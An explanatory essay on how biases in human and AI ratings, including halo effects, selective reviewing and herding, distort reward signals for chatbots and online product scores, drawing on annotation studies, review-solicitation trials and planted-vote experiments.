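Attribute questions work best when raters have an accurate opinion and need a place to record it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether these questions also help when a rater may have been misled. Online workers checked AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. A separate group gave the same texts an overall rating from 1 to 5.

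The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. A guide to repotting plants is irrelevant to someone who asked about removing stains, but it is no less accurate. The workers correctly marked such answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Response substitution is unlikely to explain this, because the form had a separate question about relevance. A halo effect fits better, since people who think an answer is bad may expect to find other faults in it.

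To test the effect of a confident tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The workers had missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter.

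The researchers admit that their own checks may be somewhat biased. The models are also long out of date, but the experiment tested readers as well as models. It also included a separate check of the facts, which the evidence on voters' liking for confident answers lacked. A confident tone can make people miss errors even when the form asks them to look for them.

### Do attribute scores stay independent?

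HelpSteer, a dataset Nvidia released in 2023, contains human scores for each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can train a reward model to predict these scores, then combine the predictions into one reward. Naming the attributes gives annotators less reason to invent their own meanings of "helpful", although helpfulness is still one of the five.

Separate scores would let a developer reward correct answers without also rewarding wordy ones. This works only if annotators judge the attributes independently. Suppose a confident tone adds the same amount, *h*, to every score. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the scores that two attributes deserve, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that add up to 1, the combined reward is

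*w*₁(*q*₁ + *h*) + *w*₂(*q*₂ + *h*) = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + *h*

A weighted average of the ratings contains all of *h*, the error added to each rating, whatever the weights are. For example, if an answer deserves 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, but its tone adds 0.5 to each, equal weights give 3.5 instead of 3.0. Giving correctness 70% of the weight gives 3.1 instead of 2.6, which is still an error of 0.5.

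A strong correlation between two attributes doesn't prove a halo effect, because a muddled answer is often also wrong. The misplaced answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment are more informative, because the researchers made one attribute worse and could see whether scores for unrelated attributes fell too. Developers could include similar answers in any set of attribute ratings.

AI judges have the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When a model gave all of an essay's sub-scores in one reply, a general impression of the essay affected them all. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved this effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained human markers in this respect.

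The equivalent for human annotators would be to give each person one attribute to judge. This would cost more, because several people would have to read every answer. It also wouldn't fully solve the problem, since someone judging only correctness would still see the answer's confident tone and could be swayed by it.

### From attributes to rubrics

Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, use narrower questions. A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular request should contain or avoid. An AI judge usually checks an answer against each item, and the developer uses the total points as the reward. A rubric for a question about descaling a kettle might award points for telling the reader to unplug it, giving the right amount of vinegar and telling them to rinse it afterwards.

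Yes-or-no answers alone do not prevent a halo effect, because Hosking and colleagues' workers gave them and still showed one. Rubrics can do better by asking more specific questions. A judge who is asked "Does it say that the round pan is smaller than the rectangular one?" knows what to look for, so a confident tone is much less likely to affect the judgment than when the question is "Is this answer factually correct?" and the judge has to work out what might be wrong.

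A rubric moves much of the judgement to whoever writes it. If that person also believes the pans are the same size, every judge who follows the rubric will reward the mistake. Tact is also hard to break into specific items. A condolence message could mention the dead person's name, express sympathy and offer help, and still be cold.

The choice of judge affects the total too. Sunkavalli found that the models' average marks for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000, although the models agreed with human markers about equally well. Replacing one model with a newer version changed the marks by up to 133 points. A developer who changes judges halfway through training may therefore see scores rise even though the answers haven't improved.

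### Who chooses the weights?

A developer who collects several scores still needs one number for training. Suppose one answer gets 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and another gets 3 and 4. If correctness has 70% of the weight, the more correct answer wins by 3.4 to 3.3. If the two count equally, the clearer answer wins by 3.5 to 3.0. With the same annotator scores, the developer's weights decide which answer the model learns to imitate.

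One way to combine the separate ratings is to choose the weights that best predict people's overall ratings, but this brings back the priorities that the separate questions were supposed to correct. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error reduced the overall rating, refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much smaller ones. A reward built from those weights would do little to discourage factual errors, even if the annotators had found them all.

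Developers can instead set the weights themselves, which at least makes the choice visible. But any weighted total lets strengths offset faults, so good layout could offset a dangerous instruction. A rubric could prevent this by capping the score of any answer that contains dangerous advice, as the product testers at THINK do for products with hazards.

When the overall score is the sum of a rubric's items, an attribute left out of the rubric has a weight of zero and can affect the score only by influencing how the judge marks the other items. With star ratings, people give the overall score themselves, so an attribute they aren't asked about can still affect it, as the viewers of *Xiao Xiao* showed.

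### Would annotators also avoid repeating a complaint?

HelpSteer's annotators score helpfulness alongside narrower attributes such as correctness, much as Mehr and Simmons's participants rated a meal overall along with its food and service. If the same effect occurs, an annotator who has already marked an answer down for errors may rate its helpfulness more generously. Flawed answers would then get higher helpfulness scores than if annotators rated helpfulness alone, while scores for good answers would stay the same. A reward model trained on these helpfulness scores would learn too small a penalty for flaws.

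The effect may be smaller for chatbots than for restaurants. Annotators may feel no need to be kind to a chatbot, and their instructions may require them to count every fault in the helpfulness score. But the consumer experiments included bookcases and sneakers, which people have no need to be kind to either. People may also avoid repeating a criticism because they think they have already made the point.

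Hosking and colleagues' main experiments cannot show whether this happens, because the overall ratings and the error checks came from different people. That arrangement also prevents the problem, since nobody can make the same complaint twice. Hosking and colleagues do report that annotators are subject to priming, where something they have just seen or done can influence their next judgement.

A developer could test the effect by asking a random half of annotators only how helpful each answer is, and the other half about its correctness and coherence as well. If the second group gave flawed answers higher helpfulness scores than the first group did, the developer would need to know which group was right. For repair guides, they could check both sets of scores against how many users finished the repair.

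## Why are ratings J-shaped, and can the missing opinions be recovered?

A better rating form improves only the ratings of people who fill it in. Most buyers and chatbot users never rate anything, and those who do are not a random sample.

On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos were four or five stars. There were also some one-star ratings but hardly any in between, which makes the distribution J-shaped. Products with more than 2,000 reviews had the same gap in the middle, so small samples don't explain it. Products that averaged only about three stars had it too.

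Information-systems researchers tested whether ratings are J-shaped because people really do love or hate most things. They had everyone in an experiment rate the same randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*. The ratings formed a single hump, with only 3% of people giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon, the same CD had a J-shaped distribution and a significantly higher average.

The researchers attribute the difference to two biases. Acquisition bias arises because the people who buy a CD are mostly those who expect to like it, so those who would have disliked it never review it. Underreporting bias arises because buyers with moderate opinions seldom post them, while delighted buyers want to brag and angry ones want to moan.

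The experiment removed both biases at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also included people who would never have bought the CD, and whether their opinions belong in the average depends on who is using it. A record company needs those opinions if it wants to know what the general public would think. A fan deciding whether to buy cares more about what other fans think, so acquisition bias may hardly be an error for them. Underreporting bias is a bigger problem, because a buyer who thought the CD was all right is as relevant to the fan as one who loved it.

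The J shape is common but not universal. In a collection of more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, more than two-thirds of the platforms had a larger share of ratings at the two ends of the scale than the 40% expected if people used all five stars equally often. Ratings were less extreme on platforms where each person reviews many things. Similarly, in an experiment, people who had to review the last product they had used gave less extreme ratings than people who could choose what to review. Practice may also make reviewing easier. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) found less underreporting bias among hotel reviewers who were familiar with posting reviews.

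Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, consider another explanation for the J shape. People with moderate experiences may lose their willingness to post a review sooner than people with extreme ones. If so, a shop that asks promptly should get more reviews from them than one that waits.

### A thousand buyers

To see how underreporting affects an average rating, suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle, and the happiest and unhappiest buyers are equally likely to rate it.

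| Buyer's opinion | Buyers | Share who rate | Ratings posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 4 stars | 350 | 4% | 14 |
| 3 stars | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 2 stars | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 star | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Average | 3.55 | | 3.99 |

The ratings buyers post are J-shaped even though their opinions have a single peak. The average posted rating is 0.44 stars higher than the average opinion because delighted buyers outnumber furious ones four to one, and both are equally likely to post.

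Now suppose the furious buyers are even angrier and 60% of them post a rating. That gives 30 one-star ratings and an average of 3.60, which is almost right. The share of one-star ratings is further from the truth, but the extra complaints happen to offset the extra praise. An accurate average therefore doesn't prove that the raters are representative.

The table includes only buyers, so acquisition bias has already affected it. If another 4,000 people looked at the kettle but didn't buy it, and would have given it an average of 2.8 stars, the average for all 5,000 people would be 2.95.

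If the shop knew the response rates, it could undo the underreporting by counting each rating as several buyers. It would divide the number of ratings at each level by the share of those buyers who respond:

60 / 0.30 = 200 buyers with a five-star opinion
6 / 0.02 = 300 buyers with a three-star opinion

Doing this at every level, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting, restores the true average of 3.55. Each three-star rating stands for 50 buyers and each five-star rating for about three, so the result depends heavily on the few people who leave middling ratings. If chance had produced eight three-star ratings instead of six, the shop would count 400 such buyers instead of 300. The larger problem is that a shop doesn't normally know how often people with each opinion leave a rating.

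### Early buyers

Acquisition bias can change over a product's life, because the first buyers are often the keenest. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, tracked the average Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books from publication until the paperback came out. The average fell for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest.

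Their explanation separates what a buyer can see before buying, such as the author's name, from what only reading reveals. People attracted by the name buy first. If they also tend to enjoy the contents more than others would, the early ratings are too high by roughly

ρ × σ × *d*

Here *d* is how much keener early buyers are than the average person, in standard deviations, σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions of the contents, and ρ is the correlation between attraction and enjoyment. If *d* is 1, σ is 0.8 stars and ρ is 0.5, early ratings will be 0.4 stars too high. If the correlation is negative, they will be too low. Li and Hitt give the example of some commercial software, whose early adopters may be very sensitive to defects.

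The curve that best fitted all the books was close to

average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156*t*)

where *t* is the number of weeks since publication. It starts at 4.31 and reaches 3.98 after ten weeks. This is the average of every rating so far, so while it falls, the newest ratings must be lower than the average on display.

A book's average could also fall because the author's friends post the first few reviews. Li and Hitt left out the first five reviews of each book and got almost the same curve. Ratings were more likely to decline for books by authors who had already published more hardbacks, which is what we would expect if fans were responsible for the high early ratings.

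For 427 of the 1,560 books with declining ratings, the average rating dropped below its long-run level before recovering. The dip lasted from about week 6 to week 19 and averaged 0.16 stars. Li and Hitt think the early fans' praise attracted readers with different tastes, whose disappointment pulled the rating down too far. If readers had allowed for the early reviewers' enthusiasm, the average should have fallen to its long-run level without dipping below it.

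### Asking every buyer

Researchers usually see only the ratings that people post. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, also had the private opinions of hotel guests who posted nothing. The hotel group emailed guests a satisfaction survey after their stay, then invited a random quarter of those who completed it to post a public review on its website. The others could still post one there unprompted.

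The data cover 389,789 guests. Karaman's statistical estimates imply the following rates of posting.

| Private score out of 10 | Posted unprompted | Posted when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Asking guests to post a review made those who had given a 7 about 160 times as likely to do so, compared with 100 times for those who had given a 10 and 40 times for those who had given a 1. Asking therefore raised the share of moderate opinions among posted reviews, although guests with extreme opinions were still more likely to post.

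Few shops could expect such high rates. These guests had just agreed to complete a survey, and people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. The hotel group also pre-filled their star rating from their survey answer.

To measure how well the reviewers represented all the guests, Karaman used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each level of opinion, it compares the share of guests who hold it with the share of reviewers who do:

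score = sum of [share of guests × ln(share of guests / share of reviewers)]

A score of zero means the two distributions are identical. The score was 0.078 for guests who posted unprompted and 0.016 for those who posted when asked. The invented kettle ratings would score 0.60, so even the unprompted hotel reviewers were fairly representative by comparison.

But inviting guests to leave reviews did not correct the average. For a typical hotel, the private scores averaged 4.41 on a five-star scale. In Karaman's simulations, the average public rating was 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited nobody. Guests who had privately given 10 out of 10 made up 35% of those invited but 43% of those who accepted. Among guests who posted reviews without an invitation, very unhappy guests were also heavily overrepresented, and their low scores offset some of the excess praise, as in the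 kettle example.

The private scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Only about 2% of the guests who received the survey completed it, and the data include only members of the hotel group's loyalty scheme. Both averages omit guests who never joined the scheme or who disliked the hotel enough to ignore its emails.

Requests can also move complaints from one website to another, since a guest who has already complained on the hotel's own site may well see no need to complain again elsewhere. The group first tried requests for a week at randomly chosen hotels. Over the next 120 days, the 151 American hotels in the trial received an estimated 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than they otherwise would have. The size of the drop is very uncertain because hotels typically got fewer than one such review in that time.

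Shops have had some success with the same approach. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* examined four online retailers that emailed invitations to random samples of confirmed buyers. The invitations brought in a new group of reviewers and made the reviews more representative.

### Paying for reviews

Airbnb tested paying guests for reviews in a randomised trial between 2014 and 2016, using about 655,000 listings that had received a booking but no reviews. If a guest had not posted a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing one.

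*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports that the coupon raised the share of stays with a review from 24% to 37%, while the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the additional reviews must have averaged about 4.28 stars. The guests who reviewed because of the coupon were therefore somewhat less happy than those who would have reviewed without it.

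But 63% of the guests still posted nothing. If their ratings would also have averaged 4.28 stars, the average for all guests would be 4.33, but it would be 3.84 if theirs would have averaged 3.5. We can't tell from the trial which is closer to the truth, because nobody collected these guests' private opinions. Stays that led to a complaint to Airbnb were still less likely to be reviewed, which suggests that some of the worst experiences were still missing from the ratings.

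The coupon also introduced a new form of selection. When the site offered one, the reviewed stays were cheaper and shorter, probably because $25 matters more to someone on a tight budget. And among guests who gave the same number of stars, those who reviewed for a coupon had, on average, had a worse experience than those who reviewed without one.

The additional reviews did not detectably change the number of nights sold or revenue, because treated listings got slightly more bookings but for shorter stays. Part of the reason for the small effect is that untreated listings soon got a review from someone else, so the median wait for a first review differed by only six days. Airbnb also hid star averages until a listing had three ratings and rounded them to the nearest half star, so one more honest rating rarely changed what later guests saw. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They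 Matter for Sales* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) describes a general difficulty with asking for reviews. Companies send requests to potential reviewers, but the benefit goes to later buyers, who may need reviews of different products.

Reviews of employers provide a clearer test of whether payment makes raters more representative. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018) recruited workers on an online job platform, required some to review their employer, and let others choose whether to. The voluntary reviews had a different distribution from the compulsory ones, but the difference shrank when the researchers offered relatively high pay or appealed to people's wish to help others.

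Glassdoor, a website for employer reviews, has a "give to get" policy that lets people read more reviews if they contribute one. Chamberlain (2017), in *Give to Get*, analysed more than 116,000 reviews and found that the policy made ratings less polarised. It reduced the likelihood of a one-star review by 3.6 percentage points, according to HRreview's *Give to Get Policy Leads to More Balanced Company Ratings, Claims Glassdoor*. Chamberlain was Glassdoor's chief economist at the time and also worked on the experiment with Marinescu. We can't tell from the website's ratings alone whether the less polarised distribution was closer to what employees think, which is why the experiment needed a compulsory group.

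### Estimating what silent buyers think

Asking and paying both cost money, and neither reaches everyone. The paper on the CD experiment suggests getting more out of the ratings a shop already has. Its estimator supplements the average with the standard deviation of the ratings, the positions of the two peaks and the product's price. The peaks are meant to correct for the missing moderate opinions, and the price is meant to correct for the missing opinions of people who didn't buy.

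They tested it by predicting future sales. Together with past sales and the number of reviews, their measures explained 77% of the variation, more than any of five alternatives that included the simple average. Past sales probably explain part of this result. The same researchers later found that shoppers try to correct for both biases by looking at the spread of ratings as well as the average, and partly succeed. A formula that uses the spread may therefore predict sales well because it matches how shoppers read ratings, whether or not it recovers the opinions of buyers who didn't leave reviews.

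No formula can recover the missing opinions from the shape of the ratings alone. The 100 kettle ratings came from 1,000 buyers with mostly moderate views and very uneven response rates. But 1,000 buyers with a J-shaped distribution of opinions would have posted the same ratings if one in ten of each group had responded. The true average would then be 3.99 instead of 3.55. To choose between the two explanations, the shop needs information about response rates that the ratings don't contain.

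### Thumbs on AI answers

Developers meet the same problem when they use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to estimate how often a chatbot gives satisfactory answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites one deployed system whose quality was 34% based on raw ratings and 83% when "recovered". These numbers come from an earlier description of the paper's correction method, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). The word "recovered" suggests that 83% is itself an estimate, rather than a count of answers that somebody checked.

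Such an estimate depends on how much more likely we assume dissatisfied users are to press a button than satisfied ones. If they are *k* times as likely, the real odds of a good answer are *k* times the odds in the ratings. With 34% of ratings positive, the observed odds are 0.34 / 0.66, or about 0.52.

| How much more often dissatisfied users respond | Real share of good answers if 34% of ratings are positive |
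|---|---|
| Equally often | 34% |
| 2.5 times | 56% |
| 6 times | 76% |
| 9.5 times | 83% |

If topics didn't differ, the reported gap would require dissatisfied users to respond between nine and ten times as often as satisfied users, but differences between topics could account for some of the gap. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's answers are about programming, where 40% are good and users rate 20% of them. The rest are about cooking, where 90% are good and users rate 5%. Among 1,000 answers, each topic gets 40 ratings, so the raw average is 65% even if happy and unhappy users within each topic are equally likely to respond. Weighting each topic by its share of the answers gives the correct 80%.

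That method, which statisticians call post-stratification, works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic respond at the same rate. If people are more likely to press the button when their code fails, the 40% for programming is already wrong, and giving it less weight doesn't correct it.

### Why the counts cannot settle the answer

Within each topic, a developer can count the answers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down. Three things are unknown: the share of good answers, *q*, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, *r*₊ and *r*₋. The counts provide only two equations:

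thumbs-up / answers = *q* × *r*₊
thumbs-down / answers = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

Suppose 1,000 answers receive 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. All of the following explanations fit perfectly.

| Good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 50% |

A million answers with the same proportions would fit all three equally well, so more data of this kind cannot show which is right. For the same reason, a correction method that accurately predicts future clicks may still be wrong about quality.

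Morandi and Viswanathan use outside knowledge to set starting assumptions about response rates, which the data can then adjust. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a fairly wide range around each figure. They make no such assumption about quality.

They suggest that developers set these assumptions from their own counts, assuming for simplicity that about half of the answers are good. With 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, this gives response rates of 10% and 20%. But putting those rates back into the equations just returns the 50% quality the developer assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the ranges are wide enough to cover other plausible values. If quality were anywhere between 30% and 70%, dissatisfied users would be between 0.9 and 4.7 times as likely to respond. The ranges make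 the result suitably uncertain, but the developer still doesn't know what share of the answers is good.

Checking a small sample of answers would let the developer estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. If experts judged all 1,000 answers and found 700 good, for example, the developer would know that about 7% of satisfied users and 33% of dissatisfied ones respond. It could use those rates in later months without repeating the check, as long as the buttons and the users stayed much the same. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their estimates with such a sample where one is available.

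### Testing the correction

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 model had scored AI answers from 1 to 10. They treated these scores as the truth and counted any answer that scored at least 7 as good, which was 62.5% of them.

The researchers simulated the users. For each of 18 topics, they drew a response rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. The correction methods had access only to the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not to GPT-4's scores.

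| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the thumbs | 26% | 36 |
| Correction for topics only | 36% | 26 |
| Same two response rates for every topic, no outside knowledge | 85% | 22 |
| Separate response rates for each topic, no outside knowledge | 30% | 32 |
| Separate response rates, with outside knowledge | 55% | 8 |

In this test, the Bayesian methods without outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. The errors went in different directions, so a developer couldn't correct them by adding a fixed amount.

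The researchers then repeated the simulation with stronger and weaker bias. With outside knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points.

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of raw average | Error with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction made the estimate worse because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there. The correction is worth using only if the developer has good reason to think dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones.

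The method at least gives a 95% range for its estimate, and that range included the true figure in all 50 simulations with different random response rates. But the range was typically about 40 points wide. In the main test, it ran from 38% to 72%. A developer with that result would know that the raw 26% is wrong but couldn't tell whether last month's update improved the chatbot.

The outside knowledge was also unusually well suited to the simulation, because the assumed 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the researchers drew satisfied users' response rates. A real developer's assumption might be less accurate. Every simulated user also judged the answers as GPT-4 had, so nobody pressed thumbs-down because they were annoyed at something else, or thumbs-up for a confident mistake. Even a perfect correction for who responds would not remove such errors.

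Finally, the method grouped requests by topic and discarded the 49% that fitted no group. A chatbot may perform worst on unusual requests, so a developer who leaves them out could overestimate its quality.

### Opposite directions of error

Product ratings usually lean positive, but Morandi and Viswanathan assume that ratings of AI answers lean negative. The hotel data show that similar behaviour can produce both patterns. Very unhappy guests were the most likely to post a review unprompted, yet the average rating was still too high because there were far more delighted guests and the moderately satisfied ones stayed silent.

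A form with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons has no rating for moderate satisfaction. Users who get an adequate answer usually carry on with their work without rating it, so if most good answers are merely adequate, few satisfied users will respond. If dissatisfied users respond at a higher rate, the share of thumbs-up will be lower than the share of satisfied users. The number of options on the form can therefore affect whether ratings are too high or too low, even if the same people respond.

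Acquisition bias has the opposite effect. People who find a chatbot useless stop using it, so its remaining users may be easier to please than the public. Correcting for users who don't give ratings doesn't recover the opinions of those who have quit. If a chatbot's share of thumbs-up ratings rises after a price increase, its developer should check whether the answers have improved or the least satisfied customers have left.

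Selection can distort preference votes even when happy and unhappy users are equally likely to vote. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 comparisons. In 600 of them, the answers are about equally good, and each model would win half. In the other 400, the difference is obvious, and model A would win 300. If everyone voted, A would win 60% of the time. If instead visitors vote on only 10% of the close comparisons and 50% of the obvious ones, A wins 180 of 260 votes, or 69%, and its lead on a typical leaderboard scale doubles from 70 points to 141. A still ranks first, but its advantage looks larger than users would notice in everyday use.

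### What paid annotators fix

A developer can avoid underreporting bias by assigning answers to paid annotators, just as the CD experiment gave everyone the same album. If each annotator must judge every answer they receive, moderate opinions count as much as extreme ones. The developer can also choose the answers at random from real use, so that the mix of topics reflects what users ask about.

The protection is weaker if annotators can skip tasks. Someone who skips long or difficult answers leaves them to annotators with different standards, or removes them from the data. Compulsory judgements also produce more of what Ghafouri and colleagues called non-attitudes.

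Even when annotators are assigned what to rate, they have still chosen to be annotators. People who accept the work at the offered pay may differ from the chatbot's users in age, language or expertise, and correcting for response rates among annotators can't show what people who didn't take the work would have said. Weighting the annotators to match the users helps only with characteristics that the developer has recorded and that are related to how people judge answers.

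### Selection can change what a rating measures

Raters may care about different things, so who rates a product can affect both how high its ratings are and which attributes they mostly reflect. Li and Hitt suggest that early adopters of some products care more about advanced features, while later buyers prefer simplicity.

Suppose a camera deserves five stars for its features and three for ease of use. Early buyers give features 80% of the weight and rate it 4.6. Later buyers give features 30% and rate it 3.6. The average falls as later buyers arrive, although the camera hasn't changed and everybody has rated it honestly. Each group's average is right for its own members, but a later buyer who relies on the early ratings will be disappointed.

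Recruiting more raters can also change which qualities the ratings reflect. Airbnb's coupon attracted guests on tighter budgets, who may care more about value for money, so a lower average could partly reflect a different idea of a good stay. Delivery problems also prompt people to rate, which gives delivery more influence over product scores.

A chatbot's thumbs-down ratings might come mostly from programmers whose code failed, and its thumbs-up ratings mostly from people who enjoyed a conversation. The combined score would then mix programmers' judgments of correctness with other users' judgments of charm. If the company promoted the chatbot to more programmers, the score could fall even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

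Paid annotators have their own priorities, partly because they didn't make the request. An annotator who compares two guides to fixing a leaking tap can judge whether they are clear and seem correct, but the person with the leak also finds out whether the advice works. A developer could ask annotators and a random sample of users to give the same answers separate scores for correctness, clarity and usefulness. If the two groups give similar scores but prefer different answers overall, they are probably weighing the attributes differently, and recruiting more of either group won't settle whose priorities the chatbot should follow.

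## Do raters follow the ratings they see?

A book with 200 five-star reviews may get another because the next reader followed the others or because the book is good, and the record looks the same either way. Sinan Aral, who has studied the problem at MIT, told MIT News that it is hard to distinguish the effect of high quality from that of influence. Herding can occur even when ratings disagree, because early buyers with different tastes can make the ratings differ while each buyer still copies a little. To measure herding, researchers have to randomly change the ratings people see and compare the ratings that follow.

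### Planted votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether raters follow the ratings they see in *Social Influence Bias*, using a news site where users comment on stories and vote each other's comments up or down. They have not named the site, but it resembles Reddit. Over five months they followed 101,281 new comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they upvoted 4,049 of these as soon as they appeared, downvoted 1,942, and left the other 95,290 alone.

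The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 viewers would otherwise have upvoted a comment, about 13 did. Comments with a planted upvote ended with scores 25% higher on average than untouched ones.

Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, and the two roughly cancelled out. Aral thinks that people distrust negative opinions and step in to correct them. But users of this site tended to vote up anyway, and a planted vote of either kind led more people to vote. Some of the extra upvotes may therefore have come from higher turnout rather than from people correcting the downvote.

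Extra voters also complicate the 25% figure, because a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. If 100 people vote on a comment, 70 up and 30 down, its score is 40. If 120 people vote in the same proportions, the score rises by 20% to 48, even though nobody thinks better of the comment.

The researchers had records of the same users voting on many comments, so they could check whether planted votes attracted a different type of voter. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says they found little evidence of this. The share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

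Herding also depended on the topic. It appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson, an economist who was not involved in the experiment, wondered whether the difference had to do with how subjective or emotional a topic is, but the experiment could not show whether it did.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit with partly opposite results. The researchers planted votes on random samples of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments' scores. A downvote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' scores by 37%, so other users do not seem to have corrected for the planted downvotes.

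Differences in how the sites ordered comments may explain some of this. Reddit puts high-scoring comments at the top and shows only the first 200 by default, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered them by time. A Reddit comment that gets an early downvote may sink out of view of most people, including those who would have voted it up. A few very popular items also dominated the Reddit averages, so the exact percentages are less reliable than one would expect from such large samples.

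### Films that people had heard of

Voting on a comment is free, and people know nothing about a comment before reading it. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) looked for herding among customers who paid for products they might already know. They worked with a telecommunications company that rented films to television subscribers for $1.30 to $5.20.

In July 2012 the company added a menu of the 15 films that had recently received the most "likes", with the most popular first. The menu was accurate in some weeks, but in others the company swapped the positions and like counts of randomly chosen films. Over 24 weeks, 22,043 customers rented something from the menu.

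Moving a film up one place raised its weekly rentals by about 4%, so customers responded to false popularity, though not to that alone. A film that the company had moved up got 15.9% fewer rentals and 33.1% fewer likes than a film that had earned the same place. A film that it had moved down got 27.7% more rentals and 30.1% more likes than one that belonged there. Within about four weeks, rentals of both kinds of film were back to what they would have been if the company hadn't moved them.

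This recovery is weaker evidence against lasting herding than it looks, because the company undid the swaps at the end of each week. Customers no longer saw the false numbers while rentals returned to normal. The result shows that a week of undeserved popularity did not keep growing on its own, but not what would have happened if the false numbers had stayed up. Godinho de Matos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe long-term effects.

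The swaps also changed how easy a film was to find. Subscribers with the premium service saw eight films at once and had to scroll for the rest. Swaps among the first eight strongly affected what these subscribers rented, while swaps among the rest had no clear effect. Some of what looks like following the crowd may just be subscribers choosing from the films they can see without scrolling.

### When does herding matter?

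Godinho de Matos and colleagues think the customers in their study resisted false popularity because they had other information, such as advertising and reviews elsewhere. They measured how well known a film was by the number of people who had rated it on IMDb, a film database. A change of one place in the ranking had 84% less effect for the best-known quarter of films than for the others.

Among premium subscribers, a false promotion had a bigger effect on films that cost more than about $4 than on cheaper ones. People may look harder for advice when they are risking more money, and the number of likes is a form of advice. So although familiarity with a film made these customers harder to sway, having to pay more for it may have had the opposite effect.

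Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Matthew Salganik and others with songs by unknown bands. In the first, songs that appeared popular became more popular, except for the very best and worst. In the second, the researchers reversed the ranking at the start, and over time the songs moved back towards the places they deserved. Listeners didn't know these songs either, but the songs were free and people kept trying them.

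An unfair early score can therefore wear off if people form their own opinions and enough of them keep trying the product. The first condition is likely to fail for things that are hard to judge, and the second for things that people won't try without a good rating.

### The first review

*The Fateful First Consumer Review* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2021) compared vacuum cleaners sold by both Amazon and Best Buy. More than 30% of the models had a positive first review on one site and a negative one on the other. Because both sites sold the same models, product quality could not explain any later differences between the sites.

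After a year, a product's average rating was 0.29 stars lower where its first review had been negative, according to Darla Moore School of Business' *Faculty research*. It also had 36 fewer reviews there, up from 15 fewer after six months. Both gaps remained after three years, though the ratings gap shrank over time while the gap in the number of reviews grew.

Park and colleagues argue that a bad first review puts people off buying, which leaves fewer customers who could contradict it. The first review might also have influenced later customers to give lower ratings, but that wouldn't explain why there were fewer reviews.

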